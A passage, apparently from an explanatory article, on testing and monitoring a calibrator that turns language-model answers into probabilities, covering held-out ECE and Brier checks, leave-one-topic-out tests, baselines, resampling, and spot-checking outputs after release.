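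Adjusting the calibrator without new labels is risky. Derner tried a standard method that uses unlabelled answers to estimate how common each condition is in the new setting. It raised the average loss in that setting from 0.052 to 0.213.

A developer can test for most of these problems before release:

- Fit the calibrator on some labelled outputs and measure its ECE and Brier score on others. Saka's diagram of nearly perfect calibration after an isotonic fit uses the same cases for both, so it isn't evidence that the fit would hold up.
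- Leave out one topic at a time, fit on the rest and test on the missing topic. A random split won't reveal this weakness, because every topic appears on both sides.
- Compare the Brier score with that of a constant equal to the average accuracy, and with a plain count put through a logistic curve. An elaborate method that can't beat the second isn't worth its extra calls.
- Refit on random resamples of the labelled cases. When Derner did this, the fitted *v* for Gemma without reasoning landed above the limit of 5/12 in 51% of resamples, so whether the robot would ever act was close to a coin toss.

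After release, the developer has to keep checking a random sample of outputs. If 50 recent answers had a reported probability of 0.9, about 45 should be right. If the calibrator were still accurate, 40 or fewer would be right only about 2% of the time, so that result is a good reason to refit it. Between checks, a program can track figures that need no labels, such as the share of unanimous votes, the rate of ties and the number of items per answer. A sudden change in any of them suggests that the calibrator is out of date. But the sources can become less accurate without changing these figures, and only checking answers against the truth would reveal that.
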